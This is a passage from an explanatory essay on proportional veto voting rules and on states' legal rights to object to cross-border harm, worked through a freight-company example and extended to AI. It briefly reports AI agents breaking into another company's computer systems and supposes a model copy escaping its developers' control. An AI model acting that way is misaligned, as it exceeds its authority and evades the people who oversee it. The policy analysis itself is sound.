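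Moulin proved that the core is never empty, so this way of sharing vetoes always leaves at least one option unblocked, unlike the vetoes over the Moscow shops. He also proved that if groups of equal size have equal power, giving any group more blocking power than this would leave every option blocked in some disputes.

Finding the core by checking every possible group is impractical for large populations. Ten delegates can form 1,023 groups, but the number of groups that 12,000 residents can form has more than 3,600 digits. Ianovski and Kondratev found a method that avoids checking every group and is fast enough to run on a computer even with many voters. They also showed that the core can be large. When very many voters rank a few options at random, about half the options are in the core on average, so the core often rules out some options but leaves more than one.

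### The freight plans under a proportional veto

Suppose ten delegates consider the company's five plans. Seven, from the company and its customers, rank the plans A, B, C, D, E. The other three, from the residents, rank them in reverse. No group with members from both sides can block a plan, because the two sides disagree about every pair of plans.

| Plan | Group that might block it | Plans the group prefers | Group's share | Share it must exceed | Result |
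|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The three | B, C, D, E | 0.3 | 0.2 | Blocked |
| B | The three | C, D, E | 0.3 | 0.4 | Not blocked |
| B | The seven | A | 0.7 | 0.8 | Not blocked |
| C | The seven | A, B | 0.7 | 0.6 | Blocked |
| D | The seven | A, B, C | 0.7 | 0.4 | Blocked |
| E | The seven | A, B, C, D | 0.7 | 0.2 | Blocked |

Only Plan B survives, whereas a majority vote would have chosen A. Two residents' delegates could not have blocked A, because their share of 0.2 would equal the threshold, not exceed it. The exact reversal of rankings is artificial, since residents who want quiet nights would put B near the top. The result is the same however they rank the other plans, as long as they put A last.

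Veto by consumption, Ianovski and Kondratev's method for picking a winner, also selects B. Every plan starts with the same capacity, and all delegates consume their least favourite remaining plan at the same speed. The seven exhaust E, D and C, the three exhaust A, and B wins because it lasts longest.

This protection depends on having several options. On a question with two answers, a group needs more than half the votes to block either one, as under ordinary majority rule. If the company asked the same ten delegates only whether the lorries should take the district road or the motorway, the three would lose. Splitting Plan A into separate decisions would therefore take away the residents' veto unless they also received a larger share of the votes.

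### Adding options to defeat a veto

Now suppose the company adds five copies of Plan A, each with a small flaw that makes everyone like it slightly less than A, bringing the total to ten options. The residents' three delegates still prefer only B, C, D and E to A, so they would need a share above 0.6 to block it, and they have 0.3. The other seven delegates prefer A and all its copies to B, so they need a share above 0.4 to block B, and they have 0.7. They can also block C, D and E. All ten delegates together can block the copies, since everyone prefers the original, so only Plan A is left.

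A single copy would have been enough. With six options, the residents' delegates need more than 0.333 to block A but have only 0.3, while the seven need more than 0.667 to block B and have 0.7. The residents could do the same if they were allowed to add options, but they would need nine copies of Plan E to make it the only surviving option. Whoever generates the options can therefore defeat the veto without changing any votes.

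An AI planning system could do this by accident. If the company asks for the hundred cheapest plans, most will probably be Plan A with slightly different departure times. The delegates might think the long list gives them a generous choice.

One defence is to delete, before counting, any option that everyone finds worse than another. This would remove the five copies, but the company could replace them with variants that somebody likes a little better, such as a version of Plan A that uses one delegate's preferred supplier. A stronger defence is to give options different weights in the count.

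### Measuring options by probability

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, replace the number of options with their probability. They were interested in AI systems that draft a statement on which a divided group might agree. Such a system can write endless statements, so there is no fixed list to count. Instead, each set of statements has a weight, which is the probability that the system's next draft falls within it. A group *T* blocks a statement if the statements it unanimously prefers have a weight of more than

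*1 − |T|/n + ε*

where *ε* is a small tolerance. With infinitely many options, the core can be empty if *ε* is zero. For example, if everyone prefers higher numbers and every whole number is an option, there is always a better one. With any positive tolerance, some options survive.

Chooi and colleagues do not think it is a flaw that copies add weight. They imagine a system that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. If voters find the neutral summaries interchangeable, a voting rule that ignores copies would treat this as a choice between two statements, and a slight majority could choose the insult. Under the probability measure, even a small minority can block the insult because it prefers nearly all the alternatives.

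The same reasoning works against the freight company's neighbours if the company controls the system. If 60% of the planner's drafts are versions of Plan A, those versions have a combined weight of 0.6, just as they did when the company added five copies. Chooi and colleagues accept that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, picking a voter at random and having a language model write from that person's point of view. If the model wrote down each delegate's favourite plan, A would have a weight of 0.7 and E would have 0.3. The residents' delegates could no longer block A, and the seven who favour A could block everything else, so a distribution that sounds neutral would give the majority its first choice.

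An independent body could instead assign each of the original five plans a weight of 0.2 and make any copies share the weight of their original. Plan B would then win again, however many copies the company added. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a copy. A resident would treat Plans A and D as copies because both involve the same 400 lorries, even though an accountant would distinguish them because they differ by €3 million a year.

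Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on six political topics. In each test, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds and wrote a statement for each. The rules could use only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They scored each rule by how much tolerance its chosen statement needed before no group among all 100 voters could block it, so zero was the best score. On abortion, veto by consumption averaged 0.0008. The Schulze rule, which compares statements in pairs by majority vote, averaged 0.0108. Choosing the statement with the most first places averaged 0.0865, worse than choosing at random (0.0609). The rules finished in a similar order on data from a public library of real preferences.

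A language model asked to write its own compromise did fairly well for the mixed population. When all the voters were conservative, it did much worse, sometimes worse than a random statement, while veto by consumption stayed close to zero. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on its AI system to guess what an unusual group of neighbours would accept.

The experiments show that a sample can be good enough, but because the voters were simulated, they do not show whether real people would accept the outcome. The mathematical guarantee requires many more than 20 voters. To be 95% sure of a plan within a tolerance of 0.1, the basic method requires drawing about 10,800 plans and asking randomly chosen people, one after another, to remove the worst one left. The number of plans does not grow with the population, so 12,000 residents would face less than one question each on average, although the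 first person asked would have to find the worst of all 10,800 plans.

### Measuring AI policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies the veto core to an AI system's policy, which gives the probability that the system will take each action in each situation. The people concerned agree on what the actions would lead to but score the results differently. There are infinitely many policies, because the probabilities can take any value.

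Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. All the possible policies form a geometric body, so any set of policies has a volume. A group *T* of the *n* people blocks a policy if its members unanimously prefer a region whose share of the volume is at least 1 − *|T|/n* + *ε*. Earlier work on training a shared AI model proved that at least one option always remains unblocked under such a definition, and the proof carries over to policies. To find an unblocked policy, each person in turn removes the roughly 1/*n* of the original volume that they like least. The method then picks the remaining policy with the highest total score.

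Suppose the ten delegates must decide what share of the 400 lorries, from 0 to 100%, the planner should send by motorway. The seven want as little motorway traffic as possible and the three want as much as possible. Each delegate removes a tenth of the range, so the seven remove everything above 30% and the three remove everything below it. That leaves a share of 30%, which puts 120 lorries on the motorway on average. The residents get a share of what they want in proportion to their votes, and the resulting compromise was not among the company's five plans.

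Adding copies of a finished policy does not change the volume, so the company's earlier trick fails. But a similar trick works if the company can define the actions. Suppose its engineers describe the district route as six actions, one for each gate of the warehouse, and keep the motorway as a single action. The share of policies that send at least half the lorries by motorway falls from 50% to 1.6%. The cuts now meet where 5.8% of the lorries use the motorway, which is about 23 lorries instead of 120. Measuring by volume therefore moves the power to defeat a veto from the person who lists the plans to the person who builds the model, and outsiders are less likely to notice a change in the model.

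Another advantage of the volume method is that it ignores how strongly people say they feel. If a planner added up everyone's scores instead, a group could gain by doubling its own. Under the volume method, doubling the scores would not change any volumes, because the group would still prefer the same policies.

Alamdari and colleagues ran experiments with an AI system that had to decide which of five warehouses to inspect as incidents threatened them. They compared rules based on volume with simpler ones, but didn't test the veto core. In a version with five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the policy with the highest total score almost ignored one of them. A rule called max-quantile gave the most equal results. For each policy, it finds the share of all policies that each person considers no better, then picks the policy whose lowest share is highest. There is always a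 policy that gives everyone a share of at least 37%.

In the lorry example with two actions, max-quantile would send 200 lorries each way, whether the residents had three of the ten delegates or only one. That would end arguments about how many delegates each group gets, but a single delegate with eccentric views would have as much influence as the other nine together. Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need further work to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions.

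### The price of protecting minorities

Giving a minority a veto can make the result worse for the population as a whole. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) measure this loss in *k-ApprovalVeto*, and the trade-off resembles the one in Buchanan and Tullock. Each voter first approves their top *k* options, and an option's weight is its share of all approvals. Each voter then uses *k* vetoes to reduce the weight of the options they like least. When *k* = 1, only first choices count toward the weights. When *k* equals *m*, the number of options, every option has equal weight and the possible winners are exactly those in Moulin's core.

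They assume that voters and options are points in a space of opinions, and they measure how bad an option is for a voter by the distance between the two. The voting rule uses only the voters' rankings of the options. The worst case is the highest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from all voters to the lowest such total of any option. Their rule gives the following results for the ten delegates.

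| Approvals per delegate (*k*) | Surviving plan | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 times the lowest total |
| 2 | A | 5 times |
| 3 | B | 7 times |
| 4 | B | 9 times |
| 5 (Moulin's core) | B | 9 times |

No rule that uses only rankings and involves no chance can guarantee better than 3. The residents' veto starts to work at *k* = 3, when the guarantee for everyone together has weakened to 7. These are worst-case limits, and B may well have a lower total cost than A, but the delegates' rankings don't show whether it does.

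At *k* = 1, the method can tie a plan with another that every delegate prefers. Suppose one company delegate ranks the plans A, B, C, D, E and one residents' delegate ranks them E, B, C, D, A. Only A and E have first-place votes, and all five plans tie, even though both delegates rank B above C and D. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) fixes this by adding a small equal amount to every plan's weight, which makes B the only winner. If the amount is small enough, the worst case stays at 3.

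Rossi also ran sets of 500 simulated elections with 400 voters each. When the voters formed four separate clusters, adding some equal weight made a candidate near the centre more likely to win, which lowered the winner's total distance to voters. Two of the other scoring methods did even better. In the original case with ten delegates, adding equal weight does little for the residents. They would regain their veto over A only if equal weights made up more than 80% of the mixture, and the guarantee of 3 would no longer hold at that level.

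### Counting who would accept an option

A ranking shows which plans people prefer, but not which ones they would accept. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) therefore ask each voter for both a ranking and a list of acceptable options. They want a rule that can approve any number of options, including none, and leaves the final choice among them to someone else. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

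Moulin's core can fail badly by this standard. Suppose ten delegates consider eleven plans. Each delegate ranks a different one of the first ten plans last and the eleventh plan second to last, and finds only those two unacceptable. Each delegate has just enough power to block their own worst plan. Together they block the first ten plans, each of which nine delegates would have accepted, and leave only the eleventh, which all ten find unacceptable.

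Dong and colleagues' main remedy is the approval-weighted veto core. People may block only options they find unacceptable, and a group's power is its size divided by the number of people who accept the option, not by the total number of voters. This makes unpopular options easier to block, and an option survives only if at least half the voters accept it. Two delegates for the residents could not block Plan A under Moulin's rule. Under the approval-weighted rule, if the other eight delegates accept A, the two have a power of 2/8, or 0.25, which exceeds the required 0.2.

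The researchers tested their rules on five datasets, including people's judgements of AI-written answers to ethical questions and their priorities for allocating donated kidneys. In 52 of the 319 AI cases and all 60 kidney cases, a version of Moulin's core that accounts for acceptability approved at least one option that most voters rejected. In 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases, simple majority approval let through an option that a minority should have been able to block. The approval-weighted core avoids both problems by definition, so the experiments mainly show how often the other rules fail.

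A voting rule that allows every plan to be rejected needs a default outcome, and that default changes how people vote. If the freight company must keep its present network when no plan passes, residents who like Plan E have a reason to call every other plan unacceptable. If the company may instead do as it likes, its own delegates have a reason to reject every plan.

### Wind farms and spent nuclear fuel

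Rossi, and Kizilkaya and Kempe, cite two uses of the proportional veto core in planning. The first is Gamboa and Munda's 2007 study, *The Problem of Windfarm Location*. Wind farms divide communities because some residents expect damage to tourism and the landscape while others expect income and development. The study used social multi-criteria evaluation, a method Munda had proposed for bringing social choice into difficult policy problems. It compares options on several criteria and considers conflicts between social groups, so the option with the best average score does not automatically win. The second is a 2021 method by Diaz-Maurin, Yu and Ewing for evaluating long-term strategies for spent nuclear fuel. In both cases analysts used the veto as a tool, and a group that "blocked" an option in the calculation gained no legal power to stop it.

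Nuclear waste also shows how little power a proportional veto gives a small group. If the 50 American states had equal votes, Nevada would have a share of 0.02 and could block Yucca Mountain on its own only if there were more than 50 possible sites on the list. Nevada's actual veto in 2002 was much stronger, even though Congress could override it, because it did not depend on the state's share of the country.

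### Who votes, with what weight, and how honestly

The calculation starts from a list of voters, which the company can manipulate as easily as the list of plans. If it adds five delegates of its own, the residents' three delegates make up only 20% of the fifteen, and Plan A is no longer blocked. Giving one vote to each of the 12,000 residents and 180 depot workers would cause a different problem. The workers stand to lose the most per person, but they would have 1.5% of the votes and could block their worst plan only if there were at least 68 plans.

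One answer is to give more weight to the people a plan would hurt most, which Rossi's version of the core allows. If one residents' delegate had three votes and nine other delegates had one each, the residents' delegate would hold 3/12 of the votes, enough to block Plan A. But none of these methods can be used to determine the right weights. Weighting by harm requires somebody to compare lost sleep with a lost job, and the volume method is designed to avoid such comparisons.

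Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want everyone affected by an AI system to count as a stakeholder, including the general public. They accept that groups may deserve different weights at different stages of a system's development, and propose setting those weights through a democratic process, perhaps a citizens' council with expert advisers. This would take the decision away from the operator, but someone would have to choose the council, which would again raise the question of who counts as affected.

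People may also lie about their preferences. Suppose the three residents' delegates care only about the lorries. Their honest ranking puts E first, B second, and A, C and D tied for last, because those three plans all send 400 lorries through the district. They prefer only two plans to A, so they would need a share above 0.6 to block it. Both A and B survive, and the company picks A. If the delegates pretend that A is the worst plan, their share of 0.3 is enough to block it, and only B survives.

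The company's delegates could not undo this by lying in return, because a group's power to block does not depend on how anyone else votes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule that involves no chance and isn't a dictatorship sometimes rewards a false ranking. Ianovski and Kondratev found that a computer can quickly find a useful lie for a voter who expects the worst surviving option to win. They also cite research on voting by veto which found that equally shrewd voters tend to end up with the same result as honest ones. That finding offers little reassurance to residents, who are less equipped to vote strategically than a company with its own analysts and an AI planning system.

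Alamdari and colleagues suggest inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, since it is harder to fake behaviour for months than to lie on a ballot. This might work for drivers, whose choices of shifts and routes leave a record, but it would work badly for the residents, who have never lived with 400 lorries a night and so whose past behaviour cannot show how much they would mind.

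## Objections by other states

In one of the bargaining examples above, the state downstream of the freight company had a veto over river water. International law provides no such veto unless the two states have agreed to one by treaty, but it can require the company's home state to study the risk, warn its neighbour and negotiate.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Transboundary harm is harm in one state caused by activity in another. The rule against it grew out of a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. In *Trail Smelter* (1941), an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Over the course of the case, the tribunal awarded damages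 against Canada and limited the smelter's emissions.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) extended the rule beyond pollution. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors. Nobody proved who laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The court held that a state may not knowingly allow acts on its territory that violate the rights of other states.

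The International Court of Justice explained in its July 23, 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that the duty now requires a state to act with due diligence, which means using all the means reasonably available to it to prevent significant harm. A state does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. The care it owes rises with the probability and severity of the harm, and with its own wealth and expertise. It must regulate private companies as well as public bodies, enforce its regulations, and look for the information it needs to judge a risk.

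Due diligence also includes procedural duties. If a planned activity may cause significant harm in another state, the state where it would take place (the state of origin) must assess the effects. If there is a real risk of such harm, it must notify the other state and consult it in good faith where necessary to work out how to prevent the harm. General international law mostly leaves the content of the assessment to the state of origin, so objecting states prefer to rely on a treaty with detailed steps.

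### The Espoo Convention, step by step

The most developed of these treaties is the Espoo Convention of 1991, which carries environmental impact assessment across borders. Its parties include most European states, the European Union and Canada. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Screening.** The state of origin checks whether the project is on the treaty's list, which includes large dams, motorways and power stations, and whether it is likely to cause significant harm abroad.
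2. **Notification.** It informs the affected state no later than it informs its own public.
3. **Reply.** The affected state says by a set deadline whether it wants to take part. If it declines or stays silent, the remaining steps do not apply.
4. **Study.** The state of origin supplies a written assessment that covers reasonable alternatives, ways to reduce the harm and gaps in knowledge.
5. **Public comment.** People in the affected area may comment on terms equivalent to those for the state of origin's own public.
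6. **Consultation.** The two governments discuss the alternatives and precautions within a time limit that they agree at the start.
7. **Decision.** The state of origin takes account of the study, the comments and the talks, and sends the affected state its decision with reasons.

A state of origin could avoid all this by claiming at the outset that its project is harmless. The treaty therefore lets the other state take the question of harm to a commission of inquiry, according to a leaflet by UNECE, the UN commission that administers the treaty. Each side appoints one expert, and the two experts choose a third. Romania used this procedure against a shipping canal that Ukraine was dredging through the Danube delta. In 2006 the commission found that significant harm was likely, and in 2008 the treaty's parties declared Ukraine in breach. But the commission can only give an opinion, and its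 finding did not stop the canal.

The Espoo Convention applies to individual projects. A 2003 protocol extends the convention's principles to plans and programmes, but only those that public authorities prepare or adopt. The protocol could cover a government's transport plan, whether officials or an AI system drafted it, but not the freight company's Plan A.

### Two rulings against a veto

The classic ruling on whether consultation amounts to a veto is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957). Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows into Spain, where farmers use it for irrigation. France wanted to dam the lake, enlarging it from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water down another valley to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same quantity to the original river upstream of the Spanish canal. Spain argued that France needed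 its agreement.

The tribunal ruled for France. It reasoned that if a state could act only with its neighbour's agreement, the neighbour could paralyse it by an "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". Only clear evidence, such as a treaty, could justify so large a restriction on sovereignty. The tribunal also found that France did not have to suspend the work just because the two states disagreed.

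Spain still had rights under the tribunal's reading of the border treaty. It was entitled to notice even if France thought the works harmless, because a state that may suffer the effects is the judge of its own interests. France had to consider all the Spanish interests at stake, including those that no legal right protected, and try to reconcile them with its own. Breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals would have been a breach. But France could prefer its own scheme once it had reasonably weighed Spain's proposals.

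The negotiations may have helped Spain more than the ruling did. In 1953 France offered to return only as much water as Spanish users actually needed. After Spain objected, France promised in January 1954 to return all of it. The electricity company had suggested full return in 1950, so Spain's objection may not have been the only cause, but it gave France a reason to adopt the more generous plan.

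*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* concerned a state that skipped the procedure. A 1975 treaty required Argentina and Uruguay to inform a joint commission of any project that might affect the river, and then allow 180 days for talks. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank before informing the commission, and work on one began before the talks had ended.

The International Court of Justice (2010) found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. While the procedure was running, Uruguay could neither authorise nor build the mills, and even laying the foundations counted as building. The judges reasoned that negotiating would be pointless if one side could go ahead in the meantime. But the treaty did not require Argentina's consent, so Uruguay could build at its own risk once the talks had failed in February 2006.

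Argentina also had to prove that the mill was polluting the river. It pointed to abnormal plankton, clams that had lost fat and a fish with high levels of dioxins, but the Court saw no clear evidence that the mill was responsible. By 11 votes to 3, the Court found no breach of the duty to protect the river. It therefore refused to order Uruguay to pay compensation or dismantle the mill, which had by then been operating for more than two years. It held that declaring the procedural breach was sufficient satisfaction.

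In *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard criticise this separation of procedural from substantive duties as artificial, because it ruled out any remedy beyond the declaration. The objection is strong, because a government that expects its project to be harmless, or the harm to be hard to prove, loses little by starting construction early. But demolishing a working mill that has done no proven damage would be a very expensive punishment for a missed notification. An order to pay a fixed sum for each month of unlawful construction would have avoided both problems.

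The two rulings differ on suspension mainly because the treaties differed. A state that wants a pause should therefore negotiate a right to one before any dispute arises. The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers offers a model. It gives the affected state six months to reply, and the project may not go ahead during that time without its consent. If the state objects and asks for a suspension, the project can be held for up to six more months.

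### Complaints by states that have suffered no injury

Normally only an injured state can complain of a breach. A state that does not share the river has no claim over the freight company's pumping. But some obligations are owed to all states (*erga omnes*), and any state may object when another breaks them. The International Court of Justice recognised this category in 1970, and its examples included the bans on genocide and slavery.

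In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gases as one owed to all states, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. A state that has suffered no damage may demand that a breach stop, ask for assurances that it will not recur, and claim reparation on behalf of the injured states. It cannot claim compensation for itself. If the duty comes solely from a treaty, only the treaty's parties may complain of a breach.

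The Court held that the no-harm rule covers harm that builds up from the acts of many states and companies, even when one state's share is hard to isolate. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage from one state to another. It also held that a claimant can establish that a state broke its duty without proving any damage. The claimant must prove causation only if it seeks reparation, by showing a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss.

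A state with a right to object may still have no court that can hear its case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and in *East Timor* (1995) it held that this remains true even when the obligation is owed to everyone. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none, so a case against either would usually need a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly can vote to request an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they can settle what the law is and strengthen an objector's position in negotiations.

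### The freight company's river water

Suppose the freight company's home state and the downstream state have both joined the Espoo Convention and have a river treaty like the one in *Pulp Mills*. The downstream state would deal with the home state's government throughout, and the company would only have to obey that government's decisions.

Cooling water for a warehouse is not on the Espoo list. The downstream state could still ask for talks on treating the project as a listed one, but the procedure would apply only if both governments agreed, and a commission of inquiry considers only listed projects. Without that agreement, the downstream state would have to rely on the river treaty and the general duty to notify and consult. The general duty arises only if there is a risk of significant harm, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines as more than detectable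 but not necessarily serious. One warehouse would probably not pose that risk.

The downstream state would have a better case if several companies used similar planning systems that all identified the same stretch of river as the cheapest source of cooling. Ten warehouses together might warm the water enough to harm fish, although none would do so alone. The 2025 opinion requires states to assess such cumulative effects, and the home government could do so by collecting the plans. The companies' systems would miss the problem if each calculated only its own company's withdrawals.

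If the river treaty imposes a 180-day pause, the company could cool the warehouse with mains water in the meantime, as in Plan C, for about €690,000. The company would never pay more than that to avoid a single delay, so the pause gives the downstream state some bargaining power, but far less than a veto, with which it could demand nearly €1.4 million every year.

After the talks, the home government could license the pumping, explain its decision and leave the downstream state to sue over any damage. People who fish there would depend on their own government to sue. That government might instead drop the objection in exchange for a trade concession that does nothing for them. This procedure would not cover the depot closure or the night lorries, because neither causes harm across the border.

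### Whether the duty extends to AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against harm that may be irreversible. The right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must act to reduce the risk of extinction, since experts generally agree that it is above zero.

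The climate opinion supports part of this argument. The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence and held that a state may not disregard plausible signs of danger. But it used precaution as a guide to how much care a state owes and did not make it a separate obligation. It also set a stringent standard for the climate because the danger was scientifically beyond dispute, whereas experts still disagree about the chance that AI will cause extinction. Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to regulate, so a government might satisfy it by requiring careful testing when its neighbours wanted the project stopped.

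Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, concludes that states "arguably" must take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as foreign governments, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it.

International law may not require states to prevent the harm that AI agents cause online in other countries. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply only to activities that cause damage through their physical consequences. They cover fumes from a smelter, but may not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, because it sends only data. The principle in *Corfu Channel* could still apply, since it is not limited to pollution. States have also endorsed a voluntary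 UN norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful acts online. Britain and the United States have both said that they do not see enough state practice to make due diligence online a binding rule.

Secrecy makes it hard for a state to know what to object to. It cannot inspect a laboratory abroad, and the host government may know little more than the company has chosen to tell it. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where direct evidence would be found. A state harmed by an AI system could ask for the same allowance, but this would be of little use before any harm had occurred.

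Private ownership of an AI agent is only a limited obstacle to holding a state responsible. Just Security points out that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. The Court dealt with the same objection about privately owned sources of greenhouse gases, and answered that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the company's conduct is not attributable to it. Foreseeability remains a problem, because a state can argue that nobody expected an agent to behave as it did, but each known incident weakens that defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a government could hardly call a similar intrusion abroad unforeseeable.

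Causation is harder to deal with. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the law does not settle what share of the responsibility, if any, belongs to the American developer. The objecting state could still allege that the United States had regulated too little, since that claim requires no proof of damage, but compensation would require a clear causal link. The patients' own government could also regulate the company that offers the chatbot, which is simpler than objecting. States most need a right to object when they cannot regulate anyone who contributes to the harm.

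It is also unclear whether a state that has suffered no harm could complain about AI. The Court based its climate finding on shared parts of the environment. By analogy, a danger to all of humanity would seem to concern every state at least as much as the atmosphere does, but no court has put computer networks in the same class.

### A frontier AI project

Suppose a company in state A wants to train a model and then run thousands of copies of it. The company's engineers expect the model to outperform human experts at breaking into computer networks. State B fears that criminals will steal the model or that a copy will escape its developers' control.

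The Espoo Convention lists power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, but not the training of AI models. If the data centre burned gas on that scale to generate its own electricity, state B might be able to comment on the emissions, but not on the model. A treaty for AI would need its own list. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the website of a Geneva security institute, finds that rules and proposals in several countries already single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations or more. It suggests a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with a test of capabilities, as an international reference. With such a threshold, state B could ask for notice without first proving that the model was dangerous. The threshold would need regular revision, since developers learn to do more with less computing.

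State A would next have to assess the risk. A US executive order of June 2026, which GCSP describes, directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. That may be enough time to find dangerous abilities, but by then the company has already trained the model, and somebody could already have stolen it. A procedure meant to protect state B would have to begin before training.

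Notification would be the most difficult step politically, because State A might be telling a rival how capable its companies' next model would be. The Espoo Convention allows parties to withhold information to protect industrial secrets or national security. State A could perhaps give the date of the training run, the dangerous abilities it expected and the precautions against theft, without disclosing how the model worked. State B could then propose stricter security or joint tests by scientists from both countries.

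If the talks failed, state A could proceed at its own risk, as Uruguay did. That rule works tolerably well for a pulp mill, because a court can later order compensation or even demolition, but not for a model that might cause a catastrophe no court could put right. The case for a longer suspension than *Pulp Mills* allowed is therefore strongest for projects whose worst outcome is irreversible.

A passage in *Lake Lanoux* would count against state B. Spain had complained that the works would give France the physical means to cut off its water. The Arbitral Tribunal replied that technology constantly gives states new means of breaking their promises, and that states may possess such means without the permission of those they might threaten. State A could say the same of its model. But the tribunal was discussing deliberate misuse, and it refused to presume bad faith. State B mainly fears theft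 and accident, which can happen even if state A's intentions are honest, and the duty of due diligence applies to both risks.

### What states had agreed by December 2026

None of the recent agreements on AI creates a procedure like Espoo's. The United States and China have come closest to exchanging warnings. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that humans must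 always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

An early warning through an incident channel may stop one state from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel concerns events that have already begun, and it connects only two governments. Neither government has announced a duty to disclose a planned project, answer an objection or wait before proceeding.

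The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, has more participants and looser terms. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory could cite these promises when objecting to another's project, but it would have nowhere to take the complaint.

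On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework remains a request, and the UN's existing bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, can assess evidence and host discussions but do not hear disputes. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke argues that the UN could broker agreements between states and help spread enforceable rules. Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, finds the current patchwork of AI governance too narrow, too exclusive or impossible to enforce. For most of those countries, a right to notice would be a considerable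 gain, since other states' companies develop most of the AI systems that affect them.

A state that wants to contest another's AI project must rely on diplomacy, the general duty of due diligence and any court whose jurisdiction both states accept. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state afraid of a rival's project may sabotage it, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The lack of a legal channel makes such coercion more tempting.

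## Compensation, regulators and built-in limits as alternatives to a right to object

A right to object helps people who hear of a plan in time, organise themselves and find a body that will consider their objection. Many of the 12,000 residents would manage none of this. They could still be protected if the company had to pay for the harm, a regulator limited it, or the AI system had built-in limits.

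### Payment instead of permission

When two people's interests collide, such as one neighbour's wish to make noise and another's wish for silence, the law must decide who has the right, or entitlement, and then how to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish two main ways. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may override the entitlement by paying a price set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. A house can have both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's consent but a government building a road can take the house and pay its assessed value.

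The choice of rule affects which plan the freight company adopts. Plan B, the motorway detour, costs it €900,000 a year more than Plan A.

| Rule | If each resident loses €50 a year (€600,000 in total) | If each loses €100 (€1.2 million in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents have no entitlement to quiet | Plan A, and the company pays nothing | Plan A, and the company pays nothing |
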